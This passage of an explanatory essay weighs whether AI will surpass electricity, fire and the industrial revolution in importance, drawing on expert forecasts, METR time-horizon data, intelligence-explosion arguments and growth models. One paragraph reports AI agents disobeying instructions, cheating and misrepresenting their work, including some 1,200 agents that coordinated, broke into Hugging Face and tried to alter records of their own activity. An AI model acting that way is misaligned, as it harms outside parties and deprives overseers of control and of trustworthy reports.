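People disagree about where many inventions belong. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s, while Zvi thinks it deserves a low 6 at best. The scale has no unit, so people argue with whatever numbers they can find. Zvi cites an estimate by the chatbot Claude that microwave ovens have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, when all cryptocurrencies together had a market value of about $2 trillion. This doesn't settle much, since it compares a chatbot's guess about decades of saved time with the price of an asset. Zvi also thinks credit cards could plausibly be an 8. When he polled his followers, electricity easily beat both cars and the internet, which suggests that Level 8 covers a wide range.

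The largest disagreement is over nuclear weapons. Silver admits they are an odd case but ranks them with fire, because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put them below electricity. Both rankings could be right, because Silver counts what nuclear weapons might do, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count what the weapons have done so far. Whether to count potential effects matters at least as much for AI, because most of the effects people hope for or fear haven't happened.

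Zvi thinks AI would certainly reach at least Level 8 eventually, even if models barely improved on those available when he was writing, which were at about the level of GPT-4. When he asked his followers whether the next generation would be enough to match the internet, only 45 per cent said yes. He also finds it hard to imagine AI reaching Level 9 and stopping there, because he thinks AI that mattered as much as fire could probably help build something more intelligent than people, which would make it a Level 10.

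If he is right, most of the probability that forecasters give to Level 9 should go to Level 10. But a forecast is for a particular year, and by then AI could have reached Level 9 but not yet Level 10. AI might also transform science and industry but still have to wait for laboratories and factories, which could keep it at Level 9 for a long time.

### What the LEAP panel expects by 2040

The most systematic forecasts on Silver's scale come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. LEAP also surveyed superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions) and members of the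 public.

In the summer of 2025 they asked everyone for the probability that AI's "net impact on human society" would fall at each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040. They adapted Silver's examples and listed the industrial revolution at Level 9, alongside agriculture and the wheel, so a forecast of Level 9 or above is roughly a forecast of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

The word "net" makes the question somewhat ambiguous. Some respondents may have subtracted AI's harms from its benefits, in which case AI that did vast good and vast harm would get a low score. Others may have rated the size of AI's impact regardless of whether it was good or bad, as Silver does.

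Respondents also had less reason than usual to be careful. LEAP rewards accuracy on many of its questions, but Murphy and colleagues considered this one too subjective to resolve, so they offered prizes for the best explanations instead. Nobody will be able to check in 2040 who was right, even if everyone agrees by then on what AI has done.

In that first round, experts on average gave AI a 32 per cent chance of reaching Level 9 or above by 2040 and a 16 per cent chance of ending up at Level 6 or below. The public put the chance of Level 9 or above at 22 per cent. Some of the disagreement was about AI's current level. Many of those who expected a large impact thought AI had already reached Level 7, and a few argued for Level 8. Those who expected a smaller impact often put it at Level 5 or 6, and one described it as "an extension of the Internet". Two people could therefore expect the same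 amount of change after 2025 and still give different answers for 2040.

The organisers repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts now gave a 35 per cent chance to Level 8, 24 per cent to Level 9 and 11 per cent to Level 10. Superforecasters gave 34, 23 and 8.5 per cent. The experts therefore gave a 30 per cent chance, and the superforecasters about 35 per cent, to AI mattering less than electricity.

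Some people joined or left the panel between the two rounds, so the best evidence that people changed their minds comes from those who answered both times. Among them, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. If each level is taken literally as ten times the last, the experts' rise of 0.20 means an impact about 1.6 times as large, and the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 means one almost 2.5 times as large.

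The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15 per cent of these participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 per cent lowered it by more than one. The share of experts who considered Level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38 to 53 per cent, while the whole panel's probability for Level 9 or above rose only from 32 to 35 per cent. Much of the shift therefore seems to have come from people who switched from comparing AI with social media to comparing it with electricity.

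These numbers give only limited support to company heads' claims. Electricity is at Level 8, so AI would probably have to reach Level 9 to be clearly more important, and the average expert gives that a 35 per cent chance by 2040. Fire and agriculture are at Level 9, so surpassing every earlier technology roughly means reaching Level 10, which the average expert gives an 11 per cent chance, though AI could also surpass them while staying within Level 9. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in August 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution. The industrial revolution is at Level 9 and each level is worth ten times the last, so his prediction corresponds to Level 10.

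Anyone who says that AI will *likely* be the most important technology ever by 2040 disagrees by a wide margin with both the average expert and the average superforecaster. The experts could have been too cautious, though, and Hassabis and Pichai could reply that 2040 is too early to judge. The survey doesn't rule out a much larger impact by 2100.

The same experts' median forecasts imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, under a demanding definition of AGI. Comparing medians with averages is imprecise, but some experts apparently expect AI to match the industrial revolution before it can outperform professionals at nearly all desk work, which Karnofsky's definition allows for.

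### The average level and the average impact

An average level of 8.06 sounds as though experts expect AI to be about as important as electricity. This is misleading, because the levels are logarithms. Suppose that each level really is ten times the last, and count an impact the size of electricity's, at Level 8, as 1. Level 9 is then worth 10 and Level 10 is worth 100. Using the experts' probabilities from 2026:

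expected impact = (0.35 × 1) + (0.24 × 10) + (0.11 × 100) = 13.75

The experts assign the remaining 30 per cent to Level 7 or lower. Those outcomes are worth at most 0.1 each, so they add no more than 0.03 and bring the total to about 13.8. Level 10 accounts for 11 of this, or 80 per cent, although the experts think it unlikely. The superforecasters' expected impact is about 11.2, and Level 10 accounts for 76 per cent of it.

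An impact at Level 8.06, by contrast, would be worth only 1.15. To see why the two figures are so far apart, suppose someone gives AI a 50% chance of ending up at Level 6 and a 50% chance of ending up at Level 10. The average level is 8, the same as electricity, but the average impact is about 50, because Level 10 is worth 100 and Level 6 is worth almost nothing.

The average level reasonably summarises where forecasts are centred, but it doesn't measure expected impact. If each level has ten times the impact of the one below, the experts' forecasts give AI an expected impact of 13.8, compared with 10 for fire or agriculture. Yet they give AI only about a one in nine chance of reaching Level 10. On that scale, the survey supports the claim that AI has the larger expected impact, but not that it will probably be the most important technology by 2040. How much such an unlikely outcome should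 influence decisions is a separate problem.

The 11 per cent is an average, and the published figures don't show whether it reflects moderate estimates from many experts or very high ones from a few. If nine experts in ten gave Level 10 a 3 per cent chance and the tenth gave it 83 per cent, the average would still be 11 per cent. Most of the expected impact would then come from the beliefs of a small minority.

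A deeper problem is that Silver stipulated the factor of ten rather than measuring it. Nobody has shown that agriculture mattered ten times as much as electricity, or found a unit for comparing them. Even for earthquakes, the factor depends on what is measured, since one extra unit of magnitude means ten times the ground movement but about 32 times the energy. Murphy and colleagues told respondents that the scale was "roughly logarithmic" and gave examples for each level, but the question didn't mention a factor of ten. Many respondents probably just chose the level whose examples seemed closest to what they expected of AI.

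The table below repeats the calculation with other factors. It counts the remaining 30 per cent as Level 7, which makes the expected impact slightly too high.

| Each level compared with the one below | Value of Level 9 | AI's expected impact | Share from Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 1.4 | 31% |
| 3 times | 3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 10 times | 10 | 13.8 | 80% |
| 32 times | 32 | 121 | 93% |

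If each level had two or three times the impact of the one before, AI's expected impact would be larger than electricity's but smaller than that of fire or agriculture. It would exceed theirs only if the factor were above about six. The experts' probabilities are the same in every row, so they aren't enough on their own to determine whether AI has a larger expected impact than every earlier technology.

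The calculation also doesn't account for whether the impact is good or bad. Silver counts AI taking control from humans as Level 10, and Zvi reports that Silver gave a Level 10 outcome about even odds of being very good or very bad. If the good and bad versions were equally large, they would cancel out, and the expected net benefit would fall from 13.8 to about 2.8, even if everything below Level 10 turned out well. Zvi thinks the odds at Level 10 are worse than even. On the same assumptions, the expected net benefit would be negative if the chance of the bad version were above about 63 per cent.

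## The argument that AI will surpass every earlier technology

People who give Level 10 on Silver's scale far more than the experts' 11 per cent usually have a particular argument in mind. Steam and electricity changed what people could make, but people still had to do the inventing. AI might do the inventing as well. The argument has four premises:

1. Inventions come from intelligent work.
2. Machines can come to do that work as well as people or better, and people can copy the machines.
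3. Machines that do this work will improve technology, themselves included, faster than people have.
4. Nothing will hold the resulting change below the size of earlier revolutions.

Strictly, these premises imply only that AI would match the industrial revolution. For AI to surpass it, the faster progress would also have to last long enough, which defenders of the argument tend to take for granted. Each added premise also makes the argument less likely to hold. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 41 per cent sure of all four. The first three premises are about invention itself, while the last depends on how fast an economy can absorb inventions.

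### From Good to Karnofsky

The British statistician I. J. Good published the core of the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

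Good thought the intelligence explosion would follow "unquestionably". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not follow if improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, the second designs one that is 5 per cent better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

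In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced Good's certainty with a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = design effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement

Nick Bostrom called the effort put into improving an AI system "optimisation power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". Effort rises as AI takes over more of its own design, but difficulty may rise too as designers use up the easy improvements. Progress speeds up only if effort grows faster than difficulty, and economists have since tried to measure whether it does.

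Holden Karnofsky, who had defined transformative AI in 2016, set out his own version of the argument in 2021 in a series of essays on the "most important century". His argument required only that AI automate most of the work that advances science and technology, not that a machine surpass everyone at everything. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He also addressed the suspicion that one's own century is unlikely to be so special. He concluded that this *could* be the most important century, a much more cautious claim than Good's.

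Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes general-purpose technologies from revolutionary ones. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the digital computer, transforms economies, armies and politics, but usually slowly and unevenly. Garfinkel thinks AI is beginning to look like one. It could also be a revolutionary technology if it eventually replaced human labour in most domains. The closest precedents would then be the Neolithic revolution, when people took up farming, and the industrial revolution. So AI that helps people in every field but replaces them in few would probably be comparable to electricity. Even in the revolutionary case, Garfinkel doesn't claim that AI would exceed the Neolithic and industrial revolutions.

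### Invention needs more than intelligence

Discovery also depends on experiments, institutions and luck. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a stray mould had killed the bacteria in one of his dishes, and more than ten years passed before a team at Oxford had enough penicillin to treat a patient. An older example is Heron's steam engine, which did not lead to an industrial revolution.

A defender can grant all this, because the argument requires only that more and better intelligent work produces more inventions, not that intelligence is sufficient. Fleming's luck would have been useless to someone who didn't see what the mould had done. Hardly anyone worked on penicillin for most of the 1930s, and it became a drug only after the Oxford team worked out how to purify it. More researchers would also have more chances to make lucky discoveries.

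The strength of this reply depends on the field. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take the possibility of an explosion very seriously. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Yet they accept that even AI with superhuman abilities in every area might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, exotic materials need supply chains and regulators must be satisfied. An AI system can change a piece of software and quickly find out whether the change helped, whereas experiments in biology are often slower, noisier and more expensive.

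Suppose a new drug takes three years of thought and seven years of trials. If AI cut the thinking time to zero, the drug would still take seven years, so the process would be only 1.4 times as fast. But most drugs that enter trials fail. If better thinking raised the success rate from one in ten to five in ten, the same trials would yield five times as many drugs, though each would still take seven years to test. Both sides could therefore be right about medicine, because the sceptic is describing how long each drug takes and the defender is describing how many drugs people get.

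### Copying is easy, reliability is harder

A company can copy software at almost no cost, but each copy needs computing power to run. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a company could run with AI that matched human experts. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ today. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

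The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems, but it might cost far more. However, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), nearly all then at Google DeepMind, calculate in *From AGI to ASI* that the cost of running a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years. They expect this decline to make today's abilities very cheap even if AI never gets any better.

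Having more researchers may not make up for lower quality, though. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) criticises models of research that treat quantity and quality as interchangeable. Those models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number would, then twenty million copies of a mediocre AI system wouldn't either, and the value of the copies would depend on how good the original is.

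The evidence people cite most often on this is the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR gives models software and research tasks that take skilled people known lengths of time. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate by task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the time horizon at 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

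METR warns against trusting its latest measurements. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the newest models solve some of the hardest tasks METR has. Lee gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The newest models are certainly better than their predecessors, but these measurements can't establish whether progress has sped up.

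Forecasts based on the trend depend heavily on its pace. Chan and colleagues note that the horizon used to double about every seven months but has doubled about every three months since 2024. They report a tentative extrapolation in which AI can complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Starting from 16 hours in mid-2026, doubling every four months gives about 1,000 hours by mid-2028, or half a year of full-time work. Doubling every seven months gives about 170 hours, or one month.

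Critics doubt that the horizon measures the right thing. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable, and that success at software tasks is weak evidence of how well AI would do everything else people do in 16 hours. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are unlike real jobs because a computer can score all of them, none involves working with other people, and few penalise mistakes.

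In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws on data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work there than METR's chart suggests. The length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. The data cover two companies over a few months, but they concern the kind of work that the argument is about.

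Being able to copy an AI system partly makes up for its unreliability. If a system succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Someone also has to work out which attempt succeeded. This is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program, but it may be harder than the original task when the task is choosing a research programme.

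Most of AI's best results of 2026 are easy to check. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to a version of the equations of fluid flow can break down, a 500,000-line program that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws that it found in the Linux operating system. The second premise already looks strong for work like this, but it is still a forecast for research that is hard to check.

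Good's condition that the machine be docile also matters. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent what they have done. In the worst case so far, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up a shared message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. These agents were highly capable, but a research workforce that behaves like this needs a lot of supervision, which is slow when humans do it.

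### Will progress feed on itself?

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping progress at the same rate has taken many more researchers. AI research has the same problem, but better AI software also provides more and better researchers, so the workforce could grow as the problems get harder.

Economists compare these two effects with a simple model. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and let *A* stand for the quality of that software. Then:

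growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research effort, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The ratio λ ÷ β is the return to research effort, or *r*. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is below 1, progress slows even though the machines keep getting better, as in the example where the machines never get more than 21 per cent ahead.

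Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three branches of AI research and put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. On average λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. Each doubling of quality therefore makes growth about 1.31 times (2^0.39) as fast, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and AI would advance as far in five weeks as it now does in a year.

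This calculation is less informative than it looks. If one continues it to about 19 months, only two months past the 17-month figure, the quality of the software becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model must fail somewhere, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chips can run only so fast. But the 17-month figure is so near the point where the model breaks down that it is hard to trust too. The estimates of *r* are also very uncertain. In two of the three branches, the 90 per cent interval includes values below 1. And they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from bigger machines.

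The other main objection is that AI research needs computing power, because new ideas have to be tested on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its models. If experiments have to get bigger as AI systems do, many automated researchers would mostly be waiting for chips, and Chan and colleagues accept that the limited data available would then rule out an explosion driven by software alone. The shortage matters much less if small experiments can show what will work in large systems. Only the AI companies have the data that would settle whether they can.

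Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress is already sustaining itself, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

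They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort spent improving it have both been roughly tripling each year. They set the third at 6.5, the number of points the index rises when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The second must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that AI progress sustains itself if each extra index point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

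Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is below the 15 per cent threshold. Reaching that threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were probably exaggerating, so the true figure may be lower, though they believe it is rising.

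The threshold is uncertain, however. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms are becoming ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. Using that estimate in their formula roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which would mean the loop is already sustaining itself. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than assumed, the return to it is lower and the threshold is higher.

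Tadepalli's more detailed model is similarly inconclusive. It separately tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work that AI gets out of each chip, and an explosion requires both to improve quickly. If AI only got more efficient, the tasks that still needed people would hold research back, and if it only learned new tasks, it would have to spread the same chips across more of them. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations, but that share ranges from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. The 49 per cent is therefore best read as a sign of how little anyone knows about efficiency. It is also probably too high if experiments or training run short of computing power, because the model leaves those limits out.

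METR has tested directly whether AI can find better algorithms. It used a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to spend on trying to beat a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. People seem to need about $2,500 for each 1 per cent, so they might have gained 4 per cent with the same budget. The volunteers had already found most of the easy gains, which made the test hard, and stronger models have appeared since. But self-sustaining progress would require AI to find gains after the easy ones have gone.

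### The acceleration at Anthropic

In figures published by Anthropic, Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. These figures don't measure how much faster research became. If that 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be smaller, because the work AI takes over first may well be the easiest, or larger, because AI also speeds up work that people still lead.

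Anthropic's own estimates of the total speed-up are higher than 1.35 times but modest compared with talk of an explosion. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises a report that METR published on 5 November, after examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks from August to October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI. METR's estimate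 was higher than Anthropic's own because it included models that the company had not yet released.

This is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, and it surprised some of the people who follow the subject most closely. Zvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But readers have to take much of the evidence on trust, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but was not confident about that.

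Even a true doubling would not show that the process sustains itself. AI companies have kept adding researchers and chips, and a loop too weak to sustain itself can still amplify the effect of those additions. A speed-up that kept growing while those inputs stayed flat would be evidence, but no company is likely to run that experiment on purpose. METR's figure does suggest that the loop is getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues had suspected in September. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because individual productivity can differ from the company's.

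The acceleration could also be real but narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly improves at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, the skills the loop depends on, while its other abilities improve much more slowly. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across the board. In that case, long-standing mathematical problems might be solved one after another while hospitals and building sites change little. The narrow skills could still lead to broader ones, for instance if AI discovered how to learn a new job from as few examples as a person needs. Whether that happens probably matters more for AI's place in history than whether the speed-up at one company is 1.7 or 2.

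### One technology or many

Comparing AI with electricity is fair even if AI is a whole family of technologies, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest. Electricity is also a family, which includes generators, motors, lamps and telegraphs. The four premises rely only on AI systems that can do intelligent work of almost any kind, not on the whole family, and a single language model can already translate a letter, write a program and attempt a proof.

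AI could also be part of a larger family of technologies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes AI as, among other things, the fourth stage of a revolution in computing, after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. It also proposes tests for whether AI has broken with this history, including whether systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. AI hasn't clearly met that test. Staff at Anthropic told METR that research there advances mainly with AI's help, and much less through work that AI does entirely alone.

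If the break did come, electricity would be the wrong comparison for another reason. An AI system that designed a fusion reactor and a cure for malaria would be more like the engineers and scientists who invent things than like any of their inventions. The closest comparison would be organised science, the "new method of invention" that Crafts thought mattered most about the industrial revolution. Organised science would be harder to surpass than electricity, because electric power, synthetic fertiliser and AI itself all owe much to it.

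## Explosive growth and the bottlenecks that limit it

Even if AI made invention ten times as fast, people or machines would still have to build the inventions, deliver them and learn to use them. The last premise of the argument is that these steps will not keep AI's impact smaller than that of earlier revolutions. Economists' estimates from growth models range from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to infinite output within six years. Most of the gap comes from two things nobody has measured well: how much of the economy's work machines will end up doing, and how far the work left to people will hold back the rest.

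### How growth could explode

Economic output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas raise output. This loop has long existed, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. One reason growth hasn't sped up is that ideas get harder to find. Another is that research and production both need people, and doubling output doesn't double the number of people. A richer country can buy every worker a second machine and then a third, but each one adds less output than the last.

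Automation would remove the limit set by the number of people. If a machine can do a worker's job, a richer economy can in effect build more workers. Some of the new machines produce goods, others do research, and the research makes the next machines better or cheaper. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a short equation to show what can follow:

growth rate of income = *g* × income^(Φ − 1)

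Income here is a multiple of its starting level, *g* is the starting growth rate, and Φ (phi) is the strength of the loop. The threshold for Φ is 1, as it is for the return to research on AI software. Above 1, growth keeps accelerating, and income becomes infinite after 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × *g*) years. With a starting rate of 4.2 per cent and a Φ of 2.06, that takes a little over 22 years, though the equation must stop applying before then.

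Economists use "explosive growth" both for this kind of acceleration and for growth that is simply very fast, often 30 per cent a year or more. At a steady 30 per cent, output doubles about every two years and eight months but never becomes infinite. If either kind lasted a few decades, it would change incomes more than the industrial revolution has so far.

### How much automation an explosion needs

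In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two feedback loops. In the technological loop, several kinds of research help one another. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, for example, and better software helps people design chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

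*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists, puts this condition in terms of money: growth explodes if a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. To use invented numbers, suppose a dollar returns 60 cents directly and another 30 cents through better technology. Reinvesting the 90 cents returns 81 cents, reinvesting that returns 73, and so on, until the original dollar has added $9 in all. If technology contributed 50 cents instead of 30, each round would return more than the one before, and the total would have no limit. Near the threshold, a small change in the strength of the loops therefore changes the total enormously.

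Davidson and colleagues' threshold for explosive growth is surprisingly low. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 per cent would be enough, and 8 per cent would double long-run growth. Automating a computer hardware research task does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods, because hardware research has run into diminishing returns much more slowly than other fields.

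In the best-known simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. They describe this as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it leaves out bottlenecks. They assume that a given percentage increase in what AI produces always raises total output by a fixed percentage, however scarce everything else has become. Under this assumption, a hospital would keep treating more patients as its diagnoses increased a millionfold, even with the same number of nurses.

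Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important but claim that an explosion can still happen if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to overcome them. This is a much weaker claim than a six-year timeline. They add that an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades before its growth accelerates sharply.

An earlier essay, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, gives rough odds that each loop could keep AI progress accelerating by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The loop that people discuss most, AI improving its own software, gets the lowest odds. Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation, and the essay draws on mathematical work by two of his co-authors. The odds are judgements, and they apply to progress in AI, not to growth in everything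 else.

### Machines that build and machines that invent

Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the economic literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that automating production affects growth more reliably than automating invention does, although the argument for AI's importance is mostly about invention.

Suppose machines can do everything workers do, including building more machines. Suppose also that each machine produces output worth half its cost each year, people invest 40 per cent of output in new machines, and 5 per cent of machines wear out annually. The stock of machines then grows by (0.4 × 0.5) − 0.05, or 15 per cent a year, and output soon grows at about the same rate. This growth requires no new inventions, but if research also makes the machines more productive, the growth rate rises.

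Automating research alone is less certain to have this effect. Trammell and Korinek find that it could greatly speed up growth if many automated researchers can usefully work at once, but growth could stay bounded if something else limits research. So someone who expects AI to be confined to computers for a long time should be less confident of explosive growth than someone who expects capable robots, even if both expect brilliant AI scientists.

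This could eventually happen even if robots stay expensive, because rising wages would at some point make them worth buying, provided they can be built at all. Trammell and Korinek therefore think an age of rapid growth will probably arrive some day, even if current data show no sign of it. This supports the claim that AI will *eventually* matter more than any earlier technology much better than it supports a claim about 2040. It also doesn't imply that most people would be better off, because in these models the share of income going to workers falls towards zero, and wages may rise or fall.

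People often object that the Earth has only so much land, energy and metal. Trammell and Korinek include a fixed resource, which they call land, and get:

growth rate of output = growth rate of technology ÷ land's share of income

Landowners and other resource owners receive less than 5 per cent of income today. If their share were 5 per cent and technology improved by 1 per cent a year, output would grow by 20 per cent a year once machines could do all the work. An ordinary economy with the same rate of technical progress would grow by about 1.5 per cent a year. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use energy, so Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will be a hard limit soon.

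But the formula assumes that land's share stays at 5 per cent. If better machines can't make up for a shortage of land, its share will rise as everything else becomes plentiful, and growth will slow. An input that is cheap and unimportant today can become the main limit later, and so could labour.

### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because cold weather had stiffened rubber seals called O-rings. The shuttle would have been lost even if every other part had been perfect. Partly inspired by the accident, the economist Michael Kremer developed a theory in which production is a series of tasks and failure at one ruins the rest. Economists now use "weak link" more broadly for any essential task that limits output however cheap the other tasks become.

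Computers are the best evidence that weak links matter. As Jones points out, a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can solve a huge set of equations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which equations are worth solving. Spending on computers has stayed at a few per cent of the economy because their price fell about as fast as their use grew.

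Jones also uses the example of radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. There are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more. Radiologists do many things besides reading scans, and a machine that helps with one part of a job can make the person who does the other parts more valuable.

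Economists calculate the effect of weak links using the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like wheels and bicycle frames. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even with an unlimited amount of one task. When σ is 1 or above, an unlimited amount of one task is enough to make output infinite.

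Suppose that tasks accounting for a share *s* of the economy become unlimited and free, while the quantity of everything else stays the same. Jones and Tonetti show that:

new output ÷ old output = (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The case of σ = 0.5 is the easiest to understand, because the exponent is then −1 and output works like average speed on a journey. If a traveller spends half the time on a train and half on foot, making the train instantaneous only doubles the average speed, because the walk takes as long as before. If the train took 2 per cent of the time, making it instantaneous would raise the average speed by about 2 per cent.

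Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. At σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore make the country about 2 per cent richer, which is roughly a normal year's growth.

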